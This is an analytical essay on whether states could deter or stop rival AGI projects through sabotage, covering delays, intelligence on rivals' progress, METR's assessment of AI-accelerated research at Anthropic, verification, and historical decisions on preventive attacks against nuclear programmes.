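Rivals could stop an AGI project more or less permanently if they could attack again whenever it recovered. Barnett and Scher ask whether this would be possible, because each side might learn from every attack until no method still worked. Suppose the first attack delays a project by six months, and each later one delays it by half as long as the one before. The total delay would never exceed 12 months, however many attacks there were. If the developer learned nothing, an attack every six months could hold the project back indefinitely.

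Barzashka's account of Stuxnet suggests that victims of sabotage learn from it. The United States and Israel could bomb Iran again in 2026, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to threaten them with. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so neither could expect to bomb the other's data centres year after year without facing a nuclear threat.

Repeated sabotage also requires an AI project's security to stay within what Barnett and Scher describe as a narrow range. It has to be strong enough to keep the project's models from criminals and terrorists, but weak enough for rival states to see the project's progress and interfere with it. The project's managers would have to keep security within this range as both groups of attackers improved. If AI gave criminals some of the skills that only states have now, the range would shrink and could disappear.

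Rival states may also differ in skill. China might be able to penetrate an American laboratory whose security keeps Russia out, so Russia would have to rely on cruder attacks. Commercial developers may also move outside this range of security levels by protecting their secrets from competitors.

Barnett and Scher ask whether governments could agree to give the right states access instead of relying on poor security. They look for a politically acceptable version of "putting bombs under each other's data centers". States could also ban data centres in bunkers or on submarines, so that the facilities stayed exposed to physical attack even if their software was secure. Governments would find such terms hard to accept, because the terms would let a rival damage their economies as well as their AI projects.

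Sabotage would also be more effective if the breakout time were longer. This is how long a state would need to advance secretly beyond the permitted level of AI, and rivals have to notice the attempt and stop it within that time. A project that could break out in two months with all its chips might need eight with a quarter of them, so dismantling data centres would give its rivals longer to react. Barnett and Scher warn that this may fail once AI systems can automate AI research, because even a small number of chips might then be enough. They suggest that states might have to delete such systems, but admit that deletion would be hard to verify.

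### What a few months are worth

In their critique, Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was about six months behind the United States in AI at the time. On that estimate, a six-month delay to American projects would let China catch up if its own work continued. If the United States responded by delaying China's projects for six months, the gap would be the same as before.

The faster AI improves, the more a delay of a few months from sabotage matters. If some measure of AI capability doubles every four months, a state with a six-month lead is ahead by a factor of about 2.8. If an intelligence recursion cut the doubling time to one month, the same lead would put the state ahead by a factor of 64. A delay of a few months could therefore decide who dominates during a recursion, but might make little lasting difference in a slower race.

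A delay is worth much less than a permanent stop if the rival does nothing with it. Suppose a state expects to lose 0.95 in every period once its rival has superintelligence, and gives each period 0.9 times the weight of the one before. Preventing this permanently is worth 0.95/(1 − 0.9), or 9.5. Postponing it by one period is worth 0.95, and by five periods about 3.9. A state that would accept a loss of 5 to end the threat should not accept it for either delay.

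The attacking state might still accept the loss if it could use the time to catch up, negotiate an agreement or make its nuclear forces safer. Some of this, such as sending more submarines to sea, could be done in months. Building a competitive AI industry would take longer, and so might reaching an agreement with a country it had just attacked.

The attacks that carry the least risk for the attacker are also the least likely to cause a long delay. Secret cyberattacks might carry little risk but set a project back by only weeks or months. To destroy most of a project's chips, a rival would probably have to attack many sites openly, with a serious risk of nuclear war. Iran was already at war when it attacked Amazon's data centres, so the attacks did not start one. Delaney thinks China would likewise be more willing to consider attacking American AI if the two countries were already at war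 over Taiwan. Such a war could also cut off much of the world's supply of advanced chips, so the damage would take longer to repair.

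## Whether states could tell how close a rival is

A government that wants to stop a rival's AI programme also has to know when to act, and the comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest on this point. In the Cold War, spies and satellites could count missiles and bombers, and a nuclear test took place at a definite time. AI capability has no agreed threshold, and a laboratory that makes an important advance may look no different from outside.

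### A bomb test and a training run

In an article for the Modern War Institute, RAND's Iskander Rehman uses the term threshold observability for the problem of telling how close a rival is to AGI. After the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive samples on paper filters. Some senior American officials still did not believe, or did not want to believe, that their country had lost its nuclear monopoly until they saw more intelligence.

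Rehman expects no equivalent of the paper filters for superintelligence. He doubts that either the United States or China will know exactly when the other has reached the threshold, or when its AI has properly begun to improve itself. Even the developers may be slow to recognise what they have, especially if it does not resemble a human mind.

The filters also detected a bomb that already worked. A government considering a preventive attack needs evidence of an unfinished project, which is harder to get for any technology. Foreign governments could watch Iran's enrichment plants for years before Iran could have built a weapon. Data centres are less clear evidence of an AI project, because streaming services and banks use them too.

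### What spies would look for

In a critique of deterrence by sabotage, or MAIM, for AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold explains why a rival's progress is difficult to monitor. Chips, data centres and computing power are the easiest to track, but progress also depends on better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data, which can all stay inside a laboratory. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had needed much less money and hardware than its leading American competitors. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

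Arnold describes two ways American analysts could misjudge China's progress. They might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was racing to superintelligence, when it was only preparing a national cloud-computing service. Or they might miss a powerful new model design and do nothing until it was too late.

States would have many places to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier AI, and several more in Europe. China may have the easier task, because Western laboratories are poorly protected. American analysts can study the models that Chinese companies publish, but American spies would find the companies themselves much harder to penetrate.

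Spying on an AI laboratory can itself start a crisis, because the files that reveal a rival's progress may also help the spy's country catch up. A government that discovers the theft can't easily tell whether the spies wanted to assess its progress or copy its work. It also has reason to spread false information that its programme is behind, since rivals are less likely to sabotage a programme they think is behind.

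Exaggeration can also mislead rivals. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, advises the leading state not to exaggerate the military potential of AGI if its rival is nervous. He admits that the American government has little control over this, because companies have strong reasons to make large claims to attract investors. A foreign analyst may therefore have to allow for commercial programmes that look stronger than they are, as well as secret ones that look weaker.

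### How often a warning would be right

Even good intelligence can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a rival's AI programme looks alarming in 1,000 different periods, perhaps because it is buying unusual numbers of chips or its researchers have stopped publishing, and that 5 per cent of these periods, or 50, are real bids for dominance. An intelligence agency that catches 90 per cent of the real bids gives 45 correct warnings. If it also wrongly flags 10 per cent of the 950 harmless periods, it gives 95 false ones. Only 45 of its 140 warnings, or about one in three, are right.

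The agency correctly judges nine out of ten real cases and nine out of ten harmless ones, but most of its warnings are wrong because harmless cases are far more common.

| Share of alarming periods that are real | Real bids caught | Harmless periods that set off a warning | Chance that a warning is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 10% | 8% |
| 5% | 90% | 10% | 32% |
| 20% | 90% | 10% | 69% |
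| 5% | 99% | 30% | 15% |
| 5% | 99% | 10% | 34% |
| 5% | 90% | 1% | 83% |

The fourth row could describe a frightened government that has told its analysts to react to weaker evidence, like the radar operators in Schelling's account of surprise attack. It now misses only one real bid in a hundred, but about six in seven of its warnings are false.

A government might act on a warning that is probably wrong. With the earlier values of 100 for stopping a real bid and 20 for the loss from attacking, a warning with a 32 per cent chance of being right justifies an attack that is sure to succeed, but not one with an even chance of success.

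All these numbers are invented. The share of real bids is the hardest to estimate because nobody has a record of past bids for superintelligence, so each government has to guess.

Uncertainty can also restrain an attacker. Rehman suggests that if AI makes nuclear forces easier to hide and fake, doubt about the nuclear balance could encourage arms racing but also weaken the incentive to strike first. A leader who doesn't trust the intelligence may not want to start a war based on it. Doubt is less likely to prevent secret sabotage than a large missile attack, because a government might try sabotage on much thinner evidence if it expects milder consequences from a mistake.

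### A long approach or a short one

The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks a long period of uncertainty would be more dangerous than the arrival of AGI. In her chapter of the RAND collection, she describes a "pre-AGI zone" in which states can't tell how capable their rivals are, what they intend or what they would refuse to tolerate. Each state assumes the worst and builds up its strength, which alarms the others. One may then decide it is safer to strike early. She compares this to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

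Kreps concludes that faster progress could be safer as long as governments can see it, because they would spend less time guessing and would have similar expectations about what was coming. She also hopes AGI could help leaders foresee how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions, since many crises grow out of misread signals.

The false-alarm calculation gives her some support. If each harmless period has a 10 per cent chance of setting off a warning, a government has about a 65 per cent chance of at least one false alarm over ten periods, and about 88 per cent over twenty. A shorter approach to AGI would probably contain fewer periods, but governments would also have less time to investigate each alarm.

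Her historical example is less helpful, because the Soviet Union had the bomb by 1949, before most of the crises she mentions. Each side knew the other had nuclear weapons but was still unsure how it would use them. After AGI arrives, states might likewise know what a rival's AI can do but not what the rival wants.

Kreps's case also assumes that important governments and companies can follow published test results, how much computing developers use and other signs of progress, even if the details of the models stay secret. She accepts that a state could put itself at a disadvantage by opening up while its rival stays secretive. Fast progress in secret would have the dangers of speed without the benefits she expects from visibility.

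Miles Brundage expects competition to produce that kind of haste. In 2025 he observed that companies were giving outside testers a few days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held a model back for many months. Some of the change came from better-organised safety work, but he attributed part of it to competition. Shorter testing gives everyone, including foreign governments, less time to learn what a model can do before the next one replaces it.

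Mazarr, who proposes resilience and mutual restraint as an alternative to MAIM, doubts that there will be a single decisive moment to detect. He expects superintelligence to come from "a thousand incremental steps", spread unevenly across the economy. In biology or strategic decision-making, so many causes interact that much greater intelligence may not bring proportionate gains. Scientists would still have to test the AI's discoveries, and factories would have to make the products. He also thinks developers will probably need new methods beyond today's language models, which would make progress even more uneven. If no single step lets one state dominate the others, no single step gives its rivals a good reason to attack.

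That conclusion does not quite follow. Suppose that each of 50 steps will set a declining state back by 1 unit, and that attacking would set it back by 20. No single step justifies an attack, but a state that expects all 50 would gain by attacking at the start if that would prevent them. Gradual progress reduces the pressure to attack mainly because it leaves time for better options than war, such as catching up or hiding more missiles. Mazarr himself accepts that perceptions matter at least as much as the facts, and that leaders who expected a sudden leap might act as MAIM predicts.

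### Whether a vague line can deter

Hendrycks and Khoja think governments can influence each other without agreeing on a precise threshold. They point out that laws often use deliberately vague words such as "reasonable" and still affect how people behave. A developer unsure exactly where the threshold is may stay well away from it.

A government worried about superintelligence may have to decide what is reasonable without most of the evidence a court would hear. Hendrycks and Khoja also use a comparison with cyberattacks, which has a similar weakness. Everyone would notice if a cyberattack shut down the American power grid, even if nobody had known in advance how much damage would provoke a nuclear response. With AI, a government may be unsure both where the line is and whether its rival has crossed it.

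One proposed redline is an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research. This is much clearer than "AGI" because it refers to an activity. But that activity happens inside computers an AI company already owns, so outside observers might see little difference between a laboratory where AI does 90 per cent of the research and one where it does all of it.

The last stage of automating research could speed it up more than all the earlier stages. Suppose that AI does its share of the work almost instantly and people do the rest at their old speed. Research can then go at most ten times faster than before if people still do a tenth of the work, and a hundred times faster if they do a hundredth. Experiments also take time and computing power, so the real limits would be lower. A spy's report that a laboratory had gone from 90 to 99 per cent automation might seem less important than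 it was.

The time available for a response is also in dispute. Abecassis thinks a recursion could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections of months to years. Suppose a rival needs two months to notice a recursion, check the evidence and decide what to do. If the recursion takes a year, the rival has ten months left to act. If it takes three weeks, it is over before the rival has decided what to do. To act in time, the rival would have to rely on signs that a recursion was about to start, which are less reliable.

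### What outsiders could learn about Anthropic

An evaluation in late 2026 gives some idea of how visible the approach to a recursion would be. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent more than eleven weeks at the AI company Anthropic to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Its staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing and staff numbers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Few intelligence agencies could expect this much access to a foreign laboratory.

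METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Its main estimate, based on a combined index of test scores, was 1.9 times (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analysis choices gave 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies'. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

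Much of the evidence for these conclusions is secret. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure what to make of it. A foreign government that stole the unredacted report would therefore still have to decide what the evidence meant.

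Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the missing parts include an analysis of bottlenecks. A rival would badly want to see that analysis, because bottlenecks could determine whether the acceleration continues. Mowshowitz also notes that the models Anthropic has released do not clearly show an acceleration, since a single jump and otherwise steady progress could explain them. The faster trend becomes clear only when one includes models the company has kept for its own use.

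Anthropic's public statements were more cautious than its private ones. In August it told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that, in a private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two but said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

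In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence.

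Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold for dramatically faster progress, the closest thing to a public redline for recursive self-improvement. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the reason. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

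Anthropic thus crossed its own threshold by making a forecast, which satellite images of its data centres that day would not have revealed. The rule makes sense for a company that wants to prepare early, but a similar rule between rival governments would require each government to know what the other's engineers expected.

### Better models, harder tests

METR's tests of public models raise another difficulty. METR rates a model by its "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that the abilities that matter for AI research were becoming harder to measure.

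AI models do best on tasks with answers that a computer can check. METR also tried tasks that need judgement, and its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to study next takes judgement and is a large part of research, so a rival that looked only at the rising curve for coding could overestimate how close a laboratory was to doing research without people.

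The research group Epoch AI tested this more directly in October by asking AI models to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper they had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. The models ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but their best attempt achieved only 15 per cent of the human technique's gain (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*).

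Epoch's result is consistent with METR's, because AI can greatly speed up human researchers while still being poor at inventing methods alone. The models Epoch tested were not yet doing fully autonomous research as Hendrycks and Khoja define it. But the tests covered only one technique and did not include any stronger models the companies had not released.

A test of this kind also quickly becomes less useful. Two newer models did better on Epoch's task, but they already knew about the human method, so their results were weaker evidence of their ability to invent one. An outside government would have to keep devising new tests as the old answers became public, and it would also need access to the relevant models.

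### Two readings of the same facts

A Chinese analyst who feared an American breakthrough could find plenty of support in these reports. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the Anthropic study, argues that doubling the overall rate of progress requires a much larger increase in the speed of research. Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find better methods. If each normally contributes half of the progress and computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate. If methods normally contribute more than half, two and a half times as fast may be enough.

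Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experiments matter equally, so labour has to grow by the square of the speedup in discovery. To allow for doubt about how much of the acceleration comes from AI, Cotra assumes a two- to threefold speedup in finding better methods, which implies four to nine times as much effective labour. As the easy discoveries run out, the company needs even more labour, and Cotra suggests about ten times as much. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

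The worry is that faster progress could itself speed up further progress. At twice the old speed, Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress in one year. Suppose its speed doubles again with every further two years' worth. The next two years' worth would take six months, the one after that three months, and so on, with the whole series fitting into a single year. Cotra's naive extrapolation gives a similar date, with superintelligence within a year. If the speed instead stays at twice the old rate, the next two years' worth of progress will take another year. METR's estimate of the current speed is consistent with both possibilities.

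| Evidence from late 2026 | How an alarmed government might read it | How a calm government might read it |
|---|---|---|
| METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed | The acceleration has begun to compound | Well-specified tasks at one company have improved quickly, and the estimate for all developers is 1.4 |
| Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence | The Americans are hiding how close they are | A company is protecting its secrets from competitors |
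| Anthropic says it has met its threshold | Its engineers know what the next model can do | The company has made a forecast, and no current model has shown the result |
| Models achieved 15 per cent of a human method's gain | The best models are secret, so the test means little | AI still can't do original research alone |

Both readings are defensible, because the evidence for an acceleration is fairly strong but the public evidence that it will compound is weak. The calm government has a good case that a recursion had not started by late 2026. Its case for expecting plenty of notice when one does start is weaker, since METR thought Anthropic's models might have crossed an early warning threshold months before the company acknowledged it.

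The earlier calculation shows how far apart the two governments could end up, even if equally good intelligence agencies gave them the same warning. If one initially believes that 1 per cent of alarming periods involve a real bid and the other believes that 20 per cent do, the warning raises their estimates to 8 per cent and 69 per cent. With the earlier gain of 100 and cost of 20, the second would attack and the first would not, though neither would have reasoned incorrectly.

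The danger is greater when the government with the advanced AI is the calm one. If American officials knew that their companies had hit a bottleneck, they might see no reason to reassure anyone, and could then misread China's reaction to METR's estimate.

### What verification could change

Arms control has often reduced this kind of uncertainty, but in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe think that AI is in a "dead zone" for it. They say two features together make inspections very hard. Civilian and military uses of AI look almost the same, so a quick look from outside reveals little. AI is also spread throughout the economy and the armed forces, so an inspection close enough to tell the two uses apart would reveal a lot of other information.

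International inspectors could visit a nuclear power plant without learning much about a country's tanks or aircraft, but inspectors checking what an AI model is for might have to see its algorithms, training data and plans for use. A government would worry that a rival could use this information to find weaknesses in its weapons or copy its industry. For this reason, Vaynman and Volpe reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

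They propose instead that the leading states and companies form a cartel to keep military AI distinct from civilian AI. Its members might put verifiable marks in military systems, or run them on separate hardware and isolated networks. Policy has created such differences before. In the 1960s, American and Soviet long-range missiles and space rockets had similar launch sites. By the 1970s, the armed forces had put missiles in hardened underground silos, while space agencies kept their liquid-fuelled rockets above ground. Anyone with a satellite could see the difference.

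A cartel of this kind would help a government recognise a rival's AI-guided weapons. It would be much less help in detecting recursive self-improvement, which would probably begin in a civilian company before any army used the results. Vaynman and Volpe also assume that commercial breakthroughs will remain fairly visible and that the major powers will reach them at about the same time. Anthropic's redactions and unreleased models make the first assumption somewhat less plausible.

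Less intrusive methods could still help. Kreps suggests tracking computing power, auditing hardware and measuring data centres' energy use. Hendrycks and Khoja would add checks on chip locations and AI-assisted inspections. Arnold objects that some of these tools do not exist yet and may arrive too late. Even if the tools worked, they would mostly show how much computing power a rival has, and could not easily show whether the rival is using it to answer customers' questions or to design its next model.

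Verification would be most useful if it could clear harmless projects of suspicion. In the earlier example, raising the share of real bids that an agency catches from 90 to 99 per cent barely improves its warnings, which go from 32 to 34 per cent right. If the agency instead cuts the share of harmless periods that trigger a warning from 10 to 1 per cent, 83 per cent of its warnings are right. In 1,000 alarming periods, the number of false alarms falls from 95 to about 10. An inspector who could confirm that a Chinese chip stockpile was for a cloud service would help reduce false alarms, even without discovering a secret project.

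More reliable warnings would also make an attack easier to justify. A government whose attack had only an even chance of success would hold back at 32 per cent but attack at 83 per cent. Supporters of MAIM would welcome this, because threats to sabotage real bids for dominance would be more believable and states would be less likely to sabotage harmless projects. But a state that did intend to seek dominance would have more reason to keep the inspectors out.

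METR's work at Anthropic is a small example of how inspectors might protect secrets. METR saw confidential evidence and published a conclusion without most of the details. Chinese officials would be very unlikely to accept an American nonprofit's report that an American company had redacted, so two governments would need inspectors they both trusted. The inspectors would also need an agreed way to interpret the evidence, which METR and Anthropic lacked even with access to the data.

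Vaynman and Volpe note that Iran found it harder to conceal its nuclear work because it had already accepted inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. AI inspections might work similarly if governments agreed to them while laboratories still relied on human researchers. Rivals would then notice if a state shut the inspectors out, even if they could not detect the start of recursive self-improvement itself.

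## How leaders have decided, in history and in crisis games

No government has yet had to decide whether to attack a rival's AGI programme, but several have had to make that decision about a rival's nuclear programme, and most of them waited. These governments faced much the same choice as the states in the models, between losing power later and accepting harm now to prevent that loss.

### The end of the American monopoly

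From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, roughly the position the first country with AGI would hope to be in. American officials knew the monopoly would end but misjudged when. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one the following month.

Even when only the United States had nuclear weapons, an attack did not look like a way to win. The country had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. The Soviet army could meanwhile have overrun much of western Europe. A preventive war would therefore have brought heavy losses even against an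 opponent without nuclear weapons.

The Soviet atomic test made the question of whether to strike first more urgent. President Truman's advisers projected in NSC-68, a secret policy paper of April 1950, that the Soviet Union would have 200 bombs by mid-1954, enough to do the United States serious damage in a surprise attack. They considered striking first but rejected the idea, partly because a first strike probably wouldn't end the war and partly because many Americans would find it repugnant. That August the Navy secretary, Francis Matthews, suggested in a public speech that the country should be willing to start a war to secure peace, and the administration disowned the speech. The Air Force suspended Orvil Anderson, the head of its Air War College, for similar remarks.

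President Eisenhower took preventive war more seriously in private. In September 1953, a month after the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device, he wrote to his secretary of state that an endless arms race might be unbearable. He wondered whether duty to future generations might then require the government to start a war at the best available moment. By the summer of 1954 he had decided against it. He asked senior officers what they would do after victory with a starving wasteland stretching from the Elbe to Vladivostok, and in August he told reporters that preventive war was impossible. His administration formally rejected it in a secret policy statement in January 1955.

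The early Cold War is the closest historical case to a rival approaching AGI, because the shift in power was large and the leading state foresaw it. Moral objections clearly had some influence, but nobody could show Truman or Eisenhower a plan of attack that would end the threat with consequences they could accept. They also came to think that they could live with a nuclear-armed Soviet Union as long as the United States could retaliate. In terms of the earlier model, they expected q, the share left to a declining state, to stay fairly high.

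### China's first bomb

John F. Kennedy was more alarmed by China than many of his advisers were, and feared that a Chinese bomb would be among the worst events of the 1960s. In July 1963 he told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had already listed options from sabotage to air attack.

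Lyndon Johnson's administration looked at the problem again in 1964 and worried less. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued that China's small arsenal would do little to change the balance of power and that China would use it mainly for prestige and deterrence. An attack might miss some of China's nuclear facilities, and China could rebuild the others. China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but it could cause trouble in Korea, Taiwan or Southeast Asia.

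In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation, and Johnson accepted their advice. But if the United States found itself fighting China for some other reason, it would look closely at attacking the nuclear facilities. The advisers also wanted to ask the Soviet Union about joint action, though the Soviet ambassador showed no enthusiasm.

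China tested its bomb on 16 October. American intelligence analysts had thought a test unlikely before the end of the year because they believed China did not yet have enough material. They had expected a plutonium bomb, but China tested a uranium one. Better intelligence would probably not have changed the decision, which rested on a judgement about what the bomb would mean rather than when it would arrive.

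### Soviet threats in 1969

Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on a disputed river island in March 1969, and fighting continued along the border into August. On 18 August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear facilities. Other hints of an attack followed, including a London newspaper article by Victor Louis, a journalist with links to the KGB.

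By then China had tested a hydrogen bomb and had a few nuclear weapons, some of which could probably have reached the Soviet Far East. The Soviet Union had far more, and might have been able to destroy most of the Chinese arsenal before China could use it. Soviet leaders also had to consider a long war against a country of about 800 million people. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, wrote that the defence minister had favoured a massive nuclear attack and that other officers had warned of a war without end. His account is second-hand, and historians still disagree about whether Moscow seriously considered attacking or only wanted China to negotiate.

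If the Soviet Union wanted talks, its threats succeeded. China had refused to discuss the border for months, and it returned to negotiations in October. But many Chinese leaders were frightened enough to leave Beijing, and some feared that the aircraft bringing the Soviet negotiators would carry out a surprise attack. China put its armed forces on high alert. A Soviet commander who saw this could have mistaken it for preparation for a Chinese attack, much as Schelling's account of reciprocal fear predicts. The threats also helped push China towards the United States, whose president visited Beijing in 1972.

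Supporters of deterrence by sabotage (MAIM) can take some encouragement from this case, since a nuclear power threatened another's strategic programme without causing a war, although the programme continued.

### Iraq's reactor

Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, believed that Saddam Hussein would use a nuclear bomb against Israel, and he compared the danger to the Holocaust. Iraq was building a French-designed research reactor, Osirak, near Baghdad. Saboteurs had damaged its core in a French warehouse in 1979, and an Egyptian scientist who worked for the programme was murdered in Paris in 1980. Most accounts hold Israel responsible for both attacks, but work on the reactor continued.

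Begin's experts disagreed about the danger. The heads of military intelligence and of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, both had doubts about an attack. Critics then and since have argued that the reactor was poorly suited to making a bomb quickly under French supervision and international inspection. But Begin wanted to attack before the reactor was running, which he expected within months, because bombing it after that could spread radiation over Baghdad. He also wanted to act before the election on 30 June 1981 because he thought his opponent, Shimon Peres, would not order the attack.

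Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on 7 June. Iraq had no nuclear weapons and was already fighting Iran, so it could do little to retaliate. The United States joined in condemning the attack at the United Nations and briefly delayed aircraft deliveries, consequences Begin could easily accept. Iraq later started a larger and more secret programme to enrich uranium, which Israel did not discover in time to bomb.

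### Iran in 2025

Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu described the Iranian programme in similar terms when Israel attacked it on 13 June 2025. He said Iran had enough enriched uranium for nine bombs and could build one within months. In March the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, had told Congress that Iran was not building a weapon and that its supreme leader had not authorised one. President Trump dismissed her assessment in June and said Iran had been very close to a bomb. Gabbard and Trump could both be partly right, since a country can be close to a bomb without having decided to build it.

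Attacking Iran had become considerably less risky over the previous year. Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, and damaged Iranian air defences, and Iran's ally in Syria had lost power. Iran fired about 550 ballistic missiles at Israel during the war and killed around 30 people. After American bombers struck on 22 June, Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar, but warned both countries first. A ceasefire followed. Iran retaliated far less than many people had feared, although the attack did not permanently stop its nuclear programme.

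### What five decisions can show

Splitting the American debate at the Soviet test of 1949 gives six periods to compare.

| Decision | What leaders feared if they waited | Could the target retaliate with nuclear weapons? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Soviet Union, 1945–49 | Loss of the nuclear monopoly | No | No attack |
| United States and Soviet Union, 1949–54 | A Soviet ability to destroy American cities | Yes, increasingly | No attack |
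| United States and China, 1963–64 | A bolder China, and the spread of nuclear weapons | No | No attack |
| Soviet Union and China, 1969 | More border fighting and a growing Chinese arsenal | Yes, on a small scale | Threats, then talks |
| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | An Iraqi bomb used against Israel | No | Attack |
| Israel, the United States and Iran, 2025 | An Iranian bomb | No | Attack |

Both attacks were on states that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, as the theory of preventive war predicts. But there were only six periods, and if the two attacks had fallen among them at random, there would still have been a 40 per cent chance that both hit non-nuclear targets. Nor were states without nuclear weapons always attacked. The United States held back from attacking the Soviet Union before 1949 and China in 1964.

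These famous cases also overrepresent governments that seriously considered attacking, because those governments left records or witnesses, while governments that never considered it left nothing to study. Adding other cases does not change the overall pattern much. Israel bombed a reactor in Syria in 2007. The United States considered bombing North Korea's main nuclear site in 1994 but decided against it, partly because North Korean artillery could have devastated Seoul.

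Begin and Netanyahu both said their country's survival was at stake, while American officials in 1964 decided they could accept a nuclear-armed China. In these cases, then, the leaders who attacked were the ones who believed the shift in power would be catastrophic. But Israel's opponents also had the weakest means of retaliation, and the sample is too small to separate the two explanations.

The table includes no government that expected a nuclear-armed rival to gain complete dominance over it. Truman and Eisenhower expected to lose their advantage, but not their ability to retaliate. The historical record is therefore good evidence that leaders hesitate to attack nuclear powers, but we can infer little from it about what they would do if they thought their own nuclear weapons were about to become useless.

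Nuclear weapons also do not prevent every attack on a nuclear power. In June 2025 Ukraine used drones hidden in trucks to destroy or damage strategic bombers at several Russian air bases, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. The attack came after more than three years of war between the two countries, which fits the exception Johnson's advisers made in 1964 and supports Delaney's view that China would be more willing to attack American AI during a war over Taiwan.

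### Players in the president's chair

RAND uses simulated crises to study how officials would reason about AGI. Girven, writing for RAND, reports 52 runs of nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player-hours. Each run lasts two hours, which implies an average of about 13 players per run. The players include policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry staff.

In Two Moonshots, a game described by Predd and colleagues, the players advised an American president. American intelligence agencies first reported that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Later a leading American company asked for government support because it had crossed a performance threshold that it said was AGI. The players therefore had to think first as a state that might fall behind and then as one that might already be ahead. According to Burdette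 and Demelash, the second position may be more dangerous.

The players often favoured building faster. They recommended investing, loosening energy regulations, and giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. They also wanted the government to be able to judge technical claims for itself, because they could not tell whether China's timetable or the American company's announcement was believable.

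Players disagreed about how far to go against China. Those who worried more about falling behind than about dangers to humanity wanted to speed up American work or counter China's progress, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Players' beliefs about the advantage of reaching AGI first also affected how far they would risk crisis stability.

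RAND's summary does not report how many players favoured each course, or that any group firmly refused to attack, so the exercise does not prove that American officials would reject sabotage. Even a clear refusal in all six runs would leave a lot of doubt, because if each group had a one-in-four chance of recommending an attack, all six would avoid it about 18 per cent of the time.

The difference between Tan's model and RAND's games over safety is more informative. In Tan's model of a race that both sides expect to finish, fear of catastrophe slows neither state. Some of RAND's players responded to the same fear by seeking an agreement. They may have believed that China could still be persuaded to wait, an option that Tan's basic race leaves out, or they may have found it easy to be generous in a game.

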